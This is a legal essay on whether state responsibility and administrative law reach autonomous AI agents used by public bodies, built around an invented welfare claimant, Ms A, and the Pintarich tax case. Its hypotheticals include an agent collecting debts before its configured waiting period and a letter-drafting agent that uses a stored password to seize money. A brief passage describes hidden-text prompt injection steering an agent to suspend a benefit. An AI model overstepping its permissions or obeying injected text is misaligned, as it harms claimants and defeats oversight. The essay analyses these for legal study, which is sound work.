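# Whether human rights law built around human decision-makers can reach autonomous AI agents

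## Human rights duties, the officials who carry them, and what an AI agent changes

Human rights law consists of the treaties, constitutional guarantees and statutes that limit what a state may do to people and oblige it to protect them. The two treaties that matter most here are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), the main United Nations treaty on civil rights, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies. Governments drafted both in the middle of the twentieth century, when a state could act only through people, such as a minister signing an order, a police officer making an arrest or a clerk stopping a payment. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and taking actions such as searching records, sending letters or moving money. If a public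 authority uses an agent to do the clerk's job and no official approves the steps, it is unclear how much of the existing law still applies, and how much it helps the person whose payment was stopped.

Agents can now complete long pieces of work alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation group METR, defines a "time horizon" as the length of task, measured in the hours a human expert would need, that an agent completes at a given success rate, such as half the time. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. In METR's original measurements, the length of task doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI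 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update, which adds much longer tasks, found that gains continue where a computer can check the result, but that models are weaker where work calls for judgment. A benefits clerk's work is harder to check, because no test program can establish whether a deposit was wages or a gift. The trend is therefore good evidence that agents can complete increasingly long work unsupervised, but much weaker evidence that they would get a welfare file right.

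Public bodies are adopting AI agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* (2026) lists permits, benefits claims and document validation among the jobs that agents are taking on, and PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) covers US states' use of AI to process unemployment claims. In *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, Cressman (2026) of the Urban Institute, a US research organisation, describes tools that can autonomously guide people through complicated benefits applications. Helping people apply is very different from cutting off their benefits, but the difference depends as much on what the office lets the software do as on what the software can do. The shift to AI began earlier in policing. The European Court of Human Rights' *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the Court's registry, cites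 a 2020 resolution in which European parliamentarians noted facial recognition, predictive policing and risk assessment for remand, sentencing and parole.

Staff shortages also make it harder to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an action before it takes effect and who has the time, information and power to refuse. After budget cuts, Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the US Agriculture Department, called that arrangement "untenable in our industry or in government" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). His remarks, made at an IT conference, were not about benefit decisions, and he would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection who spoke at the same event wanted to keep a human in the loop.

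### Who owes the duties

Individuals hold human rights, and governments are the "principal duty bearers", in the words of the University of Michigan's history of human rights standards. Lawyers usually divide what governments owe into three duties, which the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) defines in *Obligations of states under the main UN Human Rights Instruments*. The duty to respect requires the state not to interfere with a right itself. The duty to protect requires it to guard people against violations by others, including private companies. The duty to fulfil requires it to enable people to exercise the right. A welfare office that wrongly empties a claimant's bank account breaches the duty to respect. A government that has no law to stop a private debt collector from doing the same may breach the duty to protect.

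*General Comment No. 31* (2004) explains how these duties bind a government. It is an interpretation of the ICCPR by the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the treaty. General comments do not bind states as the treaty does, but courts give them weight. The Committee says that every branch of government and every public authority, "national, regional or local", can make the state responsible, so a town benefits office counts as much as a ministry. The executive cannot avoid that responsibility by blaming another branch. The Committee also holds that economic considerations cannot justify a failure to give effect to Covenant rights. Rojas's lack of staff may explain why an agency hands work to an agent, but on this view it would be no defence if people's rights suffered.

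### The four links in a claim

A claim that the state has violated someone's rights has four parts: an act of the state, an interference with a right, the absence of a justification, and a remedy. All four have traditionally relied on a person, though some much more than others.

A state is a legal abstraction and cannot itself open a letter or freeze an account, so rules of attribution determine when conduct counts as the state's. The standard statement of these rules is the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts (ILC Articles). The rules developed around people who hold office or take orders from people who do.

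Whether a right has been interfered with is the question that depends least on a human official. A family whose income stops is short of money whether a person or an AI agent stopped it. The Strasbourg Court treats a welfare benefit that someone is legally entitled to as a possession, and a search of bank records intrudes on private life even if no human reads them. A few rights are harder to apply to AI agents. The legal definition of torture, for example, includes intention and purpose, and it is far from obvious that an agent has either.

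Without an official, the first difficulty comes when a state must justify interfering with a right. Most rights allow some interference if the state can defend it, but absolute rights, such as freedom from torture, allow none. The Committee requires the state to show that a restriction is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The restriction must also have a basis in law and may never impair the essence of the right. This test doesn't mention officials, but courts have usually applied it by reading the reasons an official gave in a letter, or a file note recording that she thought about hardship. Officials also protected people directly, because a clerk with discretion could leave an unusual case alone. When nobody considered the case, a judge has an outcome and perhaps a log of the steps that led to it, and must decide whether those can replace a person's assessment of necessity.

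Article 2(3)(a) of the ICCPR requires states to provide an effective remedy even where the violation "has been committed by persons acting in an official capacity". The phrase rules out official immunity, so it would be a stretch to read it as excluding violations by machines, but it does show that the drafters had human officials in mind. According to the Human Rights Committee, states must investigate, stop a continuing violation and compensate the victim, none of which requires a culprit. For the gravest violations, they must also bring the perpetrators to justice, without letting them plead superior orders, and this duty does require a culprit.

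### Why domestic cases count as evidence

Few people whose benefits stop reach an international court or committee. Most go to a local tribunal and rely on national law, and the treaties assume they will. The ICCPR requires each state to give effect to the rights domestically but, as the Human Rights Committee reads it, does not require national courts to apply the treaty directly. Those courts can secure the same rights by applying "comparable constitutional or other provisions of law". Under the European Convention, a person must normally exhaust national remedies before applying to the European Court of Human Rights.

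American due process cases belong in the discussion because the United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992 with a declaration that its substantive articles are not self-executing. An American claimant therefore relies on the constitutional guarantee of due process. When the state takes something from someone, due process chiefly requires notice, reasons and a hearing before an impartial decider, whether before or after the taking. In the European Union, much of the protection comes from data protection law, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the protection of personal data a right in itself. In the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 limits when software alone may make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Its wording addresses the absence of a human official more directly than anything in the older treaties.

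These sources are limited as evidence about human rights law. A US ruling that a notice was too vague does not interpret the ICCPR. Article 22 of the GDPR binds banks and employers as well as governments, and EU legislators can amend it by ordinary legislation, which they cannot do to the European Convention. Still, judges in these cases have had to reason about software that took someone's money, and international courts have decided little that is comparable. The Strasbourg registry's paper describes the law on AI as being in its "initial stages" and expressly avoids predicting how the Court will decide. A newer treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024 and drew ten signatories that day, including the European Union and the United States. It requires its parties to keep AI systems consistent with human rights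 throughout their life cycle, so applying it still depends on working out what existing rights demand.

### Three kinds of system

People use "automated decision" for very different machines, and how far an old case can guide a new one depends on those differences.

A fixed-rule system follows instructions that a programmer wrote, such as stopping a payment when declared monthly income exceeds a ceiling. Such a rule may be unlawful, and it may affect a hundred thousand people overnight, but it treats identical files identically. A lawyer with access to the code can also find the line that caused the harm and often the official who approved it.

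A statistical system uses patterns in past data to produce a score or a match. It might flag a claimant who resembles people found to have committed fraud, or match a face to one in a police photograph. An official receives the result and decides what to do about it, though with two hundred flagged files on her desk she may exercise little judgment of her own.

An agent receives a goal, instructions and a set of permissions. It selects which records to open, draws an inference and acts on it, and each step depends on what it found in the step before. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, contrast this with software that follows explicit, deterministic rules. Their subject is copyright, patents and liability, but two of their observations also apply here. The first is that two researchers who give an agent the same question may receive quite different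 reports, because the agent came across different material along the way. In a welfare office, two claimants with identical bank statements could get different outcomes. The second is that it is difficult, sometimes impossible, to predict how closely an agent will follow its instructions. A research agent may use sources its user told it to avoid. Mukherjee and Chang also stress that the autonomy is partial, since a human still sets the overall objective and the constraints. This is true even when no human is involved at the end of the process.

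Fixed rules and agents can both produce a fully automated decision, meaning an outcome that affects a person and that no human considered before it took effect. A score can too, if the official accepts it without considering the case.

Almost all the case law concerns fixed rules and scores. Even in Strasbourg's facial recognition case law, the software identified someone for the police, who then acted. No court appears to have ruled on an AI agent that investigates, decides and acts alone for a state, so conclusions about agents rest on analogy. Rulings against fixed rules or scores apply to agents more readily than rulings that upheld them. If a court condemned a fixed-rule system because claimants had no chance to answer before they lost their money, an agent that gives them no chance either should fare no better. But a ruling that upheld a score because an official reviewed it gives very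 little support to an agent whose work nobody reviews.

### The welfare agent and Ms A

In an invented case used throughout, a welfare office deploys an AI agent to find undeclared income and recover overpayments. The agent can gather records from banks, employers and other agencies, infer income, suspend payments, send letters and collect debts from bank accounts. Officials wrote the agent's goal, granted its permissions and read a weekly total of the money recovered, but no official approves any step in individual cases.

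Ms A lives on a benefit. For fourteen months her brother has sent her 400 euros a month, which she spends on care for their mother. The agent finds the deposits, infers that they are wages, suspends her benefit, calculates a debt of 5,600 euros and takes what is in her account. She receives a letter stating that she has undeclared earnings. Any clerk who telephoned her would probably have discovered the mistake in five minutes.

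Two variants each change one fact. In the first, the agent breaks its instructions by collecting from Ms A after three days, when the office had configured it to collect nothing until a claimant has had 28 days to object. In the second, a private contractor runs the agent for the office, using its own staff and servers.

Ms A faces two separate legal difficulties. Human rights law may not apply to what the agent did, because the agent's conduct does not count as the state's. Or the law may apply in full and still not protect her, because the notice, the reasons, the hearing and the remedy all depended on an official who is no longer there.

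In the basic case the first difficulty looks small. The welfare office is plainly a public authority, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers said in a 2020 recommendation, summarised by the Strasbourg registry, that the harmful effects of algorithmic systems engage state obligations. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, however, argues that agents' actions "are not directly attributable to a state", and that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, whereas the harms an agent causes may not be foreseeable. That argument covers agents in general, many of them private and acting across borders, and is much less convincing for software that a government office installed to do its own work. It is stronger in the variants, where the agent has departed from the office's instructions or belongs to someone else. The contractor, as a company, is not bound by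 the treaties, so Ms A would have to show either that its conduct counts as the state's or that the state failed in a positive obligation, meaning its duty to take steps to protect people's rights, including against private parties.

Even if a court held the state answerable for everything the agent did to Ms A, the letter would still give no usable reasons, and the appeal officer would still be unable to say why the agent treated 400 euros a month as a wage. Conversely, the contractor might keep immaculate logs and answer complaints within a day, but if its conduct were not the state's and the state had done enough to regulate it, Ms A would have a complaint against a company and no human rights claim.

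## Whether an AI agent's act counts as an act of the state

When the welfare office's agent empties Ms A's bank account, she has a human rights claim against the state only if the law treats the taking as the state's act. It would be strange if it didn't, since the office installed the agent, gave it access to the bank and kept the money. Most international lawyers who have analysed comparable cases conclude that the act is the state's. But they give different reasons, and the choice of reason matters in more unusual cases, such as when an agent that an office set up to draft letters starts collecting debts.

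### What the ILC Articles require

Lawyers widely treat the ILC Articles as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states follow them as law, although the Articles are not a treaty. The Articles contain no rights. Primary rules, such as those in the European Convention, determine what a state owes people, and the Articles determine when the state is responsible for a breach. They apply to obligations of every kind, and in its draft report of July 2001 the International Law Commission (2001) expressly included obligations that a state owes to an individual.

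Article 2 requires that an action or omission be attributable to the state and breach one of its international obligations. It does not generally require fault. The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its official commentary that an intention to harm is irrelevant unless the particular obligation includes a mental element. Some obligations do, and others require only reasonable care, so a careful state complies with those even if harm follows. But if the right at stake forbids taking money without a lawful basis, an office that has done so cannot defend itself by proving that nobody meant to.

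Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state, whatever the organ's function or rank and whether it belongs to central or local government. Claims commissions after the Second World War regularly attributed the acts of mayors and police officers to their states. An organ may be a single office holder or an entire department, and a state cannot avoid responsibility by denying that a body is an organ if it in fact acts as one.

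Articles 5 and 8 apply mainly to contractors and other private actors. Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that guards prisoners. Article 8 covers private people who are in fact acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

Under Article 7, a state remains responsible for officials who exceed their authority or break their instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity. In the *Caire* case of 1929, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. A French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible, even assuming the officers' superiors had countermanded them, because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used means that came with it. The International Law Commission records that Spain argued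 in 1898 that, without this rule, there would usually be no practical way to prove whether an official had acted on orders. The argument applies at least as well to software whose logs are stored on the government's own servers.

Article 23 allows a state that has failed to perform an obligation to plead force majeure if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, outside its control, made performance materially impossible. The plea fails if the situation was due, even in part, to the state's own conduct, or if the state had accepted the risk.

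None of these provisions mentions machines, and the commentary on Article 2 supports two different approaches to autonomous systems. In one paragraph the Commission insists that the state acts only where "a human being or group" has acted or failed to act. In the next it calls attribution a "normative operation", which requires only that an event be "sufficiently connected to conduct" covered by one of the attribution rules. Autonomous systems seem to pose a problem under the first approach but not under the second.

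### Boutin's argument from human conduct

Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, starts from the human being. The argument runs as follows:

1. International law attributes only human conduct to states. If no person's action or omission lies behind a harmful outcome, no state is responsible for it.
2. The human conduct must also have caused the breach or contributed to it.
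3. An AI system can operate with so little influence from its operator that the operator's conduct contributes nothing of substance to the outcome.
4. Attribution must then rest on someone else's conduct, and if a system is independent enough there may be nobody whose conduct will do.

The wording of the Articles supports the requirement of human conduct well, since they refer throughout to persons, groups and bodies made up of people. Boutin is more cautious about the causal requirement, saying only that it "can be argued", and cites no article that contains it. The claim about operators is partly empirical, since it rests on the speed and opacity of AI systems and on automation bias, the tendency of people supervising a machine to accept whatever it recommends.

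Boutin then considers several kinds of military system. When a soldier uses object-recognition software as an aid while also looking at the target, the soldier's own conduct supports attribution. An air defence system in automatic mode identifies incoming threats and fires at them without human approval. Its operator may have an abort button but has very little time to press it and little idea of what is happening, so Boutin looks to the people who decided to deploy the system and who set the limits within which it may fire. Other systems recommend targets to an operator who formally decides. In those cases, attribution can rest on the operator if they exercised real judgment, or on the superiors who adopted the system if approval had become a formality.

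Boutin thinks the link to any human conduct could be too weak for future systems that people might come to regard as independent and "perhaps sentient", and that could evolve beyond human control. As a fallback, a court could treat such a system as an agent of the state under Article 8, acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Article 7 might then cover its departures from instructions. Boutin offers this reluctantly, because it implies that machines have some kind of subjectivity and so helps those who want to give them legal personality. Boutin nevertheless concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states. Such a gap would exist if nobody could answer for a harm because the system's behaviour was neither intended nor foreseeable.

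The agent in Ms A's case is far more like the air defence system than the sentient one. Officials wrote its goal, gave it permission to take money from bank accounts and switched it on. On Boutin's approach, the taking is therefore attributable to the state through the officials who made those choices. The official who only reads the weekly total adds little to the case for attribution.

Boutin also points to the earlier stage at which a state develops or buys a system. This is itself conduct of the state, and few would dispute its attribution. Boutin argues that a state must test what it acquires, must seek information from the supplier and cannot use trade secrecy or its own ignorance as an excuse. If the office adopted the agent without checking whether it could tell a gift from a wage, Ms A might complain of that decision without showing that anything the agent later did was an act of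 the state. She would still need to identify an obligation that required the check.

### Gaeta's reply

In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike*, Gaeta (2024) agrees that states act only through people but argues that those people need not have caused the breach.

Gaeta replies in part that Boutin's causal test gives inconsistent results. If the decision to deploy an air defence system counts as a cause of everything the system later does, Gaeta sees no reason why the decision to deploy a more independent system should not. And if causation stretches that far, requiring it is unnecessary. Boutin could answer that the people who activate an air defence system also fix the limits within which it fires, while nobody has fixed limits for an entity that outgrows them. But this is a difference of degree, and it gives a court no way to tell when the causal link has broken.

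The drafting history is harder for Boutin to answer. Roberto Ago, whose reports to the Commission shaped the attribution rules, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". An act belongs to the state because a rule of law assigns it to the state. The Commission took the same view in its commentary. An unlawful tax demand, for example, is the state's act because the inspector who signed it was doing the state's work, not because the signature physically caused the breach. Causation can still matter to whether the state breached an obligation, as where a rule forbids causing a certain kind of damage, but not to attribution.

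Gaeta concludes from this that a system deployed by officials is their tool, however unpredictable it may be. Its acts are attributable to the state if the people who deployed it were performing a function of the state, even when the machine's "autonomous" behaviour caused the harm.

Gaeta's reading of the Articles is more persuasive, because the Commission considered causation and left it out. The phrase "sufficiently connected" still requires some link between event and conduct, and Gaeta finds that link in the officials' decision to use the system for the state's purposes.

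Gaeta also corrects Boutin's suggestion that Article 7 could cover an AI agent that breaks its instructions, even if its conduct counted as the state's only through Article 8. Article 7 applies only to the organs, persons and entities in Articles 4 to 6. The International Law Commission's commentary confirms this, treating unauthorised conduct under Article 8 as a separate problem. This matters for Ms A because Boutin's fallback lacks the rule that would be most useful when an agent goes wrong.

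The essay ends by warning that if lawyers concede that an autonomous system's behaviour might not be an act of the state, a government could blame an unlawful attack on software that no one can explain or predict. Gaeta calls raising the doubt "a dangerous intellectual exercise", especially because states already disclose little about how they conduct military operations. This argument concerns consequences and does not prove what the law is. Still, it closely resembles Spain's argument of 1898, which helped to produce Article 7, and it applies outside war too. A benefits department that could deny responsibility for its software's mistakes would have a reason to automate the decisions it gets wrong most often.

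### Treating the system as an organ of the state

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches the same result as Gaeta for any system a commander deploys, because the commander is an organ of the state and the decision to use the system is the commander's conduct. Nobody has to prove culpability or a causal link. Pacholska cites a few scholars who would instead require the state to have direct and effective control over a fully autonomous machine, but finds that most of the literature has treated state responsibility only in passing.

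Pacholska worries about fairness to the commander. A complex system may malfunction even if it passed its legal review and the commander used it in conditions like those of its tests. If the state is responsible only because the commander acted wrongfully, the commander may face disciplinary or criminal proceedings over a defect that was very hard to find. Pacholska therefore proposes treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state, on the same footing as its organs. The proposal draws on a 1949 opinion in which the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations as, in short, any person through whom it acts. Pacholska acknowledges that the Court had people in mind and presents the extension to objects as a suggestion for what the law should become. International law does lack a general rule on a state's responsibility for its objects, and has only special regimes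 such as the one for space objects.

*Who Let the Bots Out* (Rohit Gupta, Verfassungsblog, 2024) reports similar positions from two other scholars. Jaemin Lee argues that the words "organ" and "entity" in the Articles can include an AI system if a state has delegated authority to it. Article 4 identifies a state's organs partly by its internal law, so on this reading a state could make software one of its organs. Samuli Haataja adds that nothing forbids this reading and that it serves a useful purpose. Lee still regards the larger question as unsettled, because it would be problematic to hold an owner responsible for a system that had moved beyond the owner's knowledge and control.

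Gupta objects that the Articles' drafters expected to find people behind each "organ", "entity" or "group of persons", and that the lack of a rule against a new reading does not supply a legal basis for it. The commentary mostly supports Gupta. The International Law Commission explains "person or entity" as any natural or legal person, including an office holder, a department or a commission, and software is none of these. The Commission wanted a broad reading, but its aim was to stop states from denying responsibility for bodies that act for them. For now, Lee's reading is a proposal, like Pacholska's, though it would become much more plausible if a state passed a law giving an AI system legal personality.

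Gupta argues that a state can still be responsible through the people who deploy and use a system. For a system that truly escaped human control, Gupta would rely on the state's duty to protect people from harm. That duty is weaker because it requires only reasonable effort, so a state could plead that it did its best with an unpredictable technology. Gupta overstates Boutin's position in writing that Boutin "absolves" the state when a fully autonomous system exceeds its mandate. Boutin offers Article 8 as a basis for state responsibility in that situation.

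Pacholska's concern for the commander applies much less strongly to a welfare office. In the military example, the breach consists largely of the commander's failure to take precautions, so it is hard to find the state responsible without criticising the commander. Ms A's complaint, by contrast, is that the office took money it had no right to take. The state can be responsible for that even if the officials who installed the agent behaved impeccably, because fault is not a general condition of state responsibility.

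### From weapons to welfare and policing

Almost all of this writing concerns war, as do the statements that governments have agreed on. In 2022 a UN expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed that a state is responsible for all its internationally wrongful acts, including those that involve such weapons. A legal analysis in the humanitarian journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026), prompted by the fighting in Gaza, Ukraine and Lebanon, restates the principle. The principle is correct, but it applies only to acts of the state, so it does not help determine whether an AI agent's act is one.

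The rules also apply outside war. In a passage that Gaeta quotes, James Crawford, who oversaw the completion of the Articles, wrote that the ways of identifying the state appear to be common to all its obligations. Human rights courts have used the same rules. In 1988 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held in *Velásquez Rodríguez*, a case against Honduras, that a state is responsible for what its agents do in their official capacity, even when they overstep their authority or break domestic law. Boutin also writes that many of the arguments about military AI apply to other government uses.

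Gaeta gives an example of a rule that might not apply once people are removed. Treaties on rescue at sea oblige states to require a ship's master to help anyone in distress. A crewless ship has no master on board, and lawyers now debate whether the duty applies to it. The rules on unlawful attacks do not raise this problem because they bind the warring parties directly. Most human rights obligations likewise bind the state itself. Exceptions include the definition of torture in the UN Convention against Torture, which requires the involvement of a public official or someone acting in an official capacity.

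Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and some commentators think this includes what soldiers do as private individuals. No such rule covers benefits staff or police officers, so a state's responsibility for their acts depends on the ordinary Articles on State Responsibility.

The other is that a person launches each attack. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon towards a village is using it on that occasion, so it is natural to call the whole attack the commander's act. The welfare office switched its agent on once, for its whole caseload, and no official did anything about Ms A in particular, so it is a stretch to say that one of them used a tool on her. But Article 4 does not require an act by a particular individual. The office is itself an organ of the state, it claimed the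 debt under its legal powers, and it received the money. Its omissions also count, because the International Law Commission sees no difference in principle between acting and failing to act. An office that leaves a collection system running without checking individual cases is failing to act every day. No court has yet reasoned this way about an AI agent, but each step applies an established rule.

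Policing includes both easier and harder cases. If software matches a face and an officer makes the arrest, the officer's conduct is the state's, and no theory about machines is needed. If a police AI agent freezes a suspect's account by itself, the case is the same as Ms A's. An armed or restraining robot would be closest to the cases in the weapons literature, though the special rule for armies would not apply. Not every argument about targeting applies outside war. Pacholska finds it defensible that an attack on civilians resulting from an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the laws of war. That argument concerns what one rule of war prohibits, so it has no bearing on whether an office may keep a carer's money because its software made a reasonable guess.

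### Ms A's money under each theory

| | The agent takes the money as configured | The agent collects after 3 days, although the office had set a 28-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Boutin | Act of the state, through the officials who deployed the agent and set its permissions | Probably an act of the state, through the decision to deploy; doubtful if the claim has to rest on Article 8 |
| Gaeta | Act of the state, because officials used a tool to perform a state function | The same, since the tool's malfunction does not affect attribution |
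| Pacholska, Lee and Haataja | Act of the state, through the decision to deploy or because the agent counts as an organ or entity | Act of the state under Article 7, if the agent counts as an organ or entity |
| Gupta | Act of the state, through the people who deployed the agent | The same, with the duty to protect in reserve |

Everyone agrees on the basic case. The early collection is more revealing because the theories describe it differently. If the agent is a tool, Article 7 does not apply, because nobody disobeyed an order. A setting failed, as it might in a franking machine that posts a demand three weeks early, and the office still sent the demand. If the agent is an organ or something like one, Article 7 applies in full and Ms A can rely on *Caire*, because the agent broke its instructions while using bank access that the office had given it to do the office's work.

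Boutin's fallback would serve Ms A worst. An agent that collects on day three is not following its instructions on that point, so she would have to prove that the office directed or controlled what it did. International courts have disagreed about how much control this takes, according to the *International Law Commission Report* extracted in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook. The International Court of Justice held that general dependence and support are not enough, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said in *Tadić* that the necessary degree of control varies with the facts. Under either test, the fallback is needed only when a system is very independent, which also makes control harder to prove.

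The office might accept all this and plead force majeure, arguing that the early collection was an unforeseeable malfunction. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually regard a simple mechanical failure of a weapon as force majeure, but distinguishes it from a design failure. Gaeta thinks the conditions would be hard to meet even for an autonomous weapon that strikes the wrong target. They look harder still to meet in a welfare office. The malfunction did not make it materially impossible to respect Ms A's rights, because the office could have required a person to release each payment and could have returned the money the next morning. Agents are also well known to depart from their instructions sometimes, so an office that lets one collect debts without supervision has probably taken on that risk.

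### An agent nobody asked, and an agent somebody stole

Attribution becomes uncertain when an agent does a job that no official deployed it to do. Suppose the office installed an agent only to draft letters. While looking for a template, the agent finds a stored password for the debt recovery system, treats collection as a quick way to close files, and takes Ms A's money.

The officials who deployed this agent were performing a state function, but a different one, so Gaeta's test does not give a clear answer. For human officials, the International Law Commission distinguishes between overstepping a role and conduct so remote from it that the law should treat it as private. Unlike a police officer, a drafting agent has no private life in which to commit private wrongs, which favours attribution. The Commission's test of apparent authority also favours attribution, since Ms A received an official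 letter and the money went to an official account. But both tests apply only to the acts of a person or body, and the agent is one only if Pacholska or Lee is right. Their proposal would clearly make a difference only in this situation.

Otherwise Ms A has to rely on what the office itself did. It gave the software an open-ended goal, left a password within its reach and kept the proceeds. Her case is stronger if the same thing happened to other people, because the Commission accepts that the line between official and private conduct may not matter when the conduct is recurrent and the state ought to have known of it and stopped it. If it happened only once, and the office noticed and refunded her within a day, it is an open question whether the state did anything wrong.

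Attribution is also difficult when an outsider interferes with the agent. A fraudster might hide text in a document so that the agent reads it as an instruction and wrongly suspends Ms A's benefit. The agent is still doing the office's work with the office's powers, though badly, so it is reasonable to treat the suspension as the office's act. If thieves instead steal the agent's credentials and use them to move her savings into their own account, the conduct is theirs, and the state is responsible only for its own failure to prevent it. The Tehran embassy case is a loose precedent, where the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible because its authorities failed to take appropriate steps when they plainly should have.

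How much the office should have done depends on what it could have foreseen. Marques, a law and cybersecurity researcher writing in 2026 about states' cyber operations, argues that the known ways of manipulating AI systems are so well documented that a state can hardly call them unforeseeable. On this account, only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented attack might break the causal chain between the state's decision to deploy a system and the harm. Marques treats foreseeability as part of causation, which Gaeta thinks has no place in attribution. But foreseeability is still a sensible standard for judging whether the office secured its agent properly, and for judging a plea of force majeure.

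The state is most likely to avoid responsibility altogether when no competent office could have anticipated the attack. Even then, under Article 27 of the ILC Articles, it must comply again once the circumstance that excused it has passed. If the office learns that thieves used its system against Ms A and still leaves her benefit suspended, the suspension from then on is the office's own act.

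## Whether a machine's output counts as a decision

Even if the taking of Ms A's money is an act of the state, she may not be able to appeal against it. She would have to start with a domestic tribunal, and domestic statutes usually grant an appeal, written reasons and often judicial review to a person affected by a "decision". If the office could show that its agent's output was not a decision, Ms A might have a good complaint but no tribunal with the power to hear it.

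Judges can identify a decision by a mental test or by an effects test. Under a mental test, a person with authority must have considered the matter and reached a conclusion. Under an effects test, the state need only have acted officially and changed somebody's position. When a clerk stops a payment, there is a decision under both tests, so courts rarely had to choose between them. When an AI agent stops a payment and no official knows, there is a decision only under the effects test.

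Whether a human rights treaty has been violated depends mostly on effects. The right to a remedy in Article 13 of the European Convention applies to a violation whether or not anyone decided to commit it. So if a national court told Ms A that there was no decision to appeal against, the state would still owe her some other way to seek a remedy. That is an inference, though, and a claimant who had to establish it in Strasbourg would wait years for the money she needs for rent.

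### The letter that nobody read

The leading case on whether a decision requires a mental process is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). It is a tax and administrative law case in which nobody relied on human rights, but its reasoning could determine who gets a hearing.

Joseph Pintarich filed several years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a bill for A$1,156,787.72, including about $821,000 in tax and about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, who had the authority to grant it but mistakenly believed he could waive no more than $75,000.

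The two men spoke by telephone in early December. Celantano's note records that he wanted the tax paid in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "be all over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to take to his bank. Celantano then typed some details into one of the hundreds of templates the office used, and a computer system generated a letter and sent it from another location without Celantano reading it.

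The letter offered to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015. It described this as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest, although it was about $318,000 less than the account balance. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him money, and he paid on the due date. In February Celantano told the accountant that the office was still considering the interest. In May the office refused most of the request and demanded another $344,604.90. A year later it agreed to waive part of the interest.

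Pintarich argued that the December letter had already waived the interest and that the office could not decide the same request again. He lost the appeal two to one, although all three judges agreed with his reading of the letter.

Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. The letter was the manifestation, but Celantano had reached a conclusion only about when Pintarich could pay, and no other official had considered the interest, so there was no decision to waive it. The judges accepted that people might think this unfair, and that it could make official letters less reliable, but they thought the situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

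Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have judged the act from the outside, by asking whether the conduct arose in the agency's normal practice and whether it "would be understood by the world at large as being a decision". Celantano was doing his job, handling a request the office had assigned to him, and he meant to send a letter. If he had dictated one and signed a mistyped version without checking it, nobody would doubt that he had made a decision. Kerr also found it artificial for the tax office to stand by the part of the letter that set a payment date while disowning the part about interest. He warned that complex decisions made without any human mental process were becoming ordinary and that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static".

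Kerr's argument is stronger, partly because the majority relied on weak authority. They took their test from a refugee case in which the tribunal member had plainly reached a conclusion and the dispute was over whether he could still change it. The majority answered that the test was sound in general but conceded that it might not suit every issue.

The tax office could have made the less drastic argument that Celantano did make a decision, but an invalid one that the office was free to treat as having no effect. It chose not to. The distinction matters a great deal to the person affected, because an invalid decision can still be challenged, and the agency has to explain what went wrong. If there was no decision, the agency need only produce an official who never thought about the question.

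Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, reports that in October 2018 Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success. The refusal set no precedent, so the Full Federal Court's ruling stands, but the High Court has not endorsed its reasoning. Later courts have not settled how broadly the ruling applies. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, includes a warning that there is not yet "clear and definitive guidance from the courts" on whether a person must exercise every discretion.

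### What the mental test would do to an agent's work

The ruling is narrower than it appears. Pintarich got a hearing because he was formally challenging the later refusal, and the December letter mattered only to his argument that the refusal came too late. The majority said that cases about which decisions a court can review gave them little help. But where a tribunal can act only if there is a decision, the same definition could prevent an appeal.

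The Pintarich majority would find it easier to conclude that there was no decision in Ms A's case than in Pintarich's, because Celantano had at least spoken to Pintarich, while no official in Ms A's welfare office had heard of her. The agent did gather evidence, draw an inference and choose an action, but on the majority's reasoning that would not make a decision, even if it counted as a mental process. The majority looked for a conclusion by the Deputy Commissioner or an officer who held his powers, and the agent has no such powers unless a statute says otherwise.

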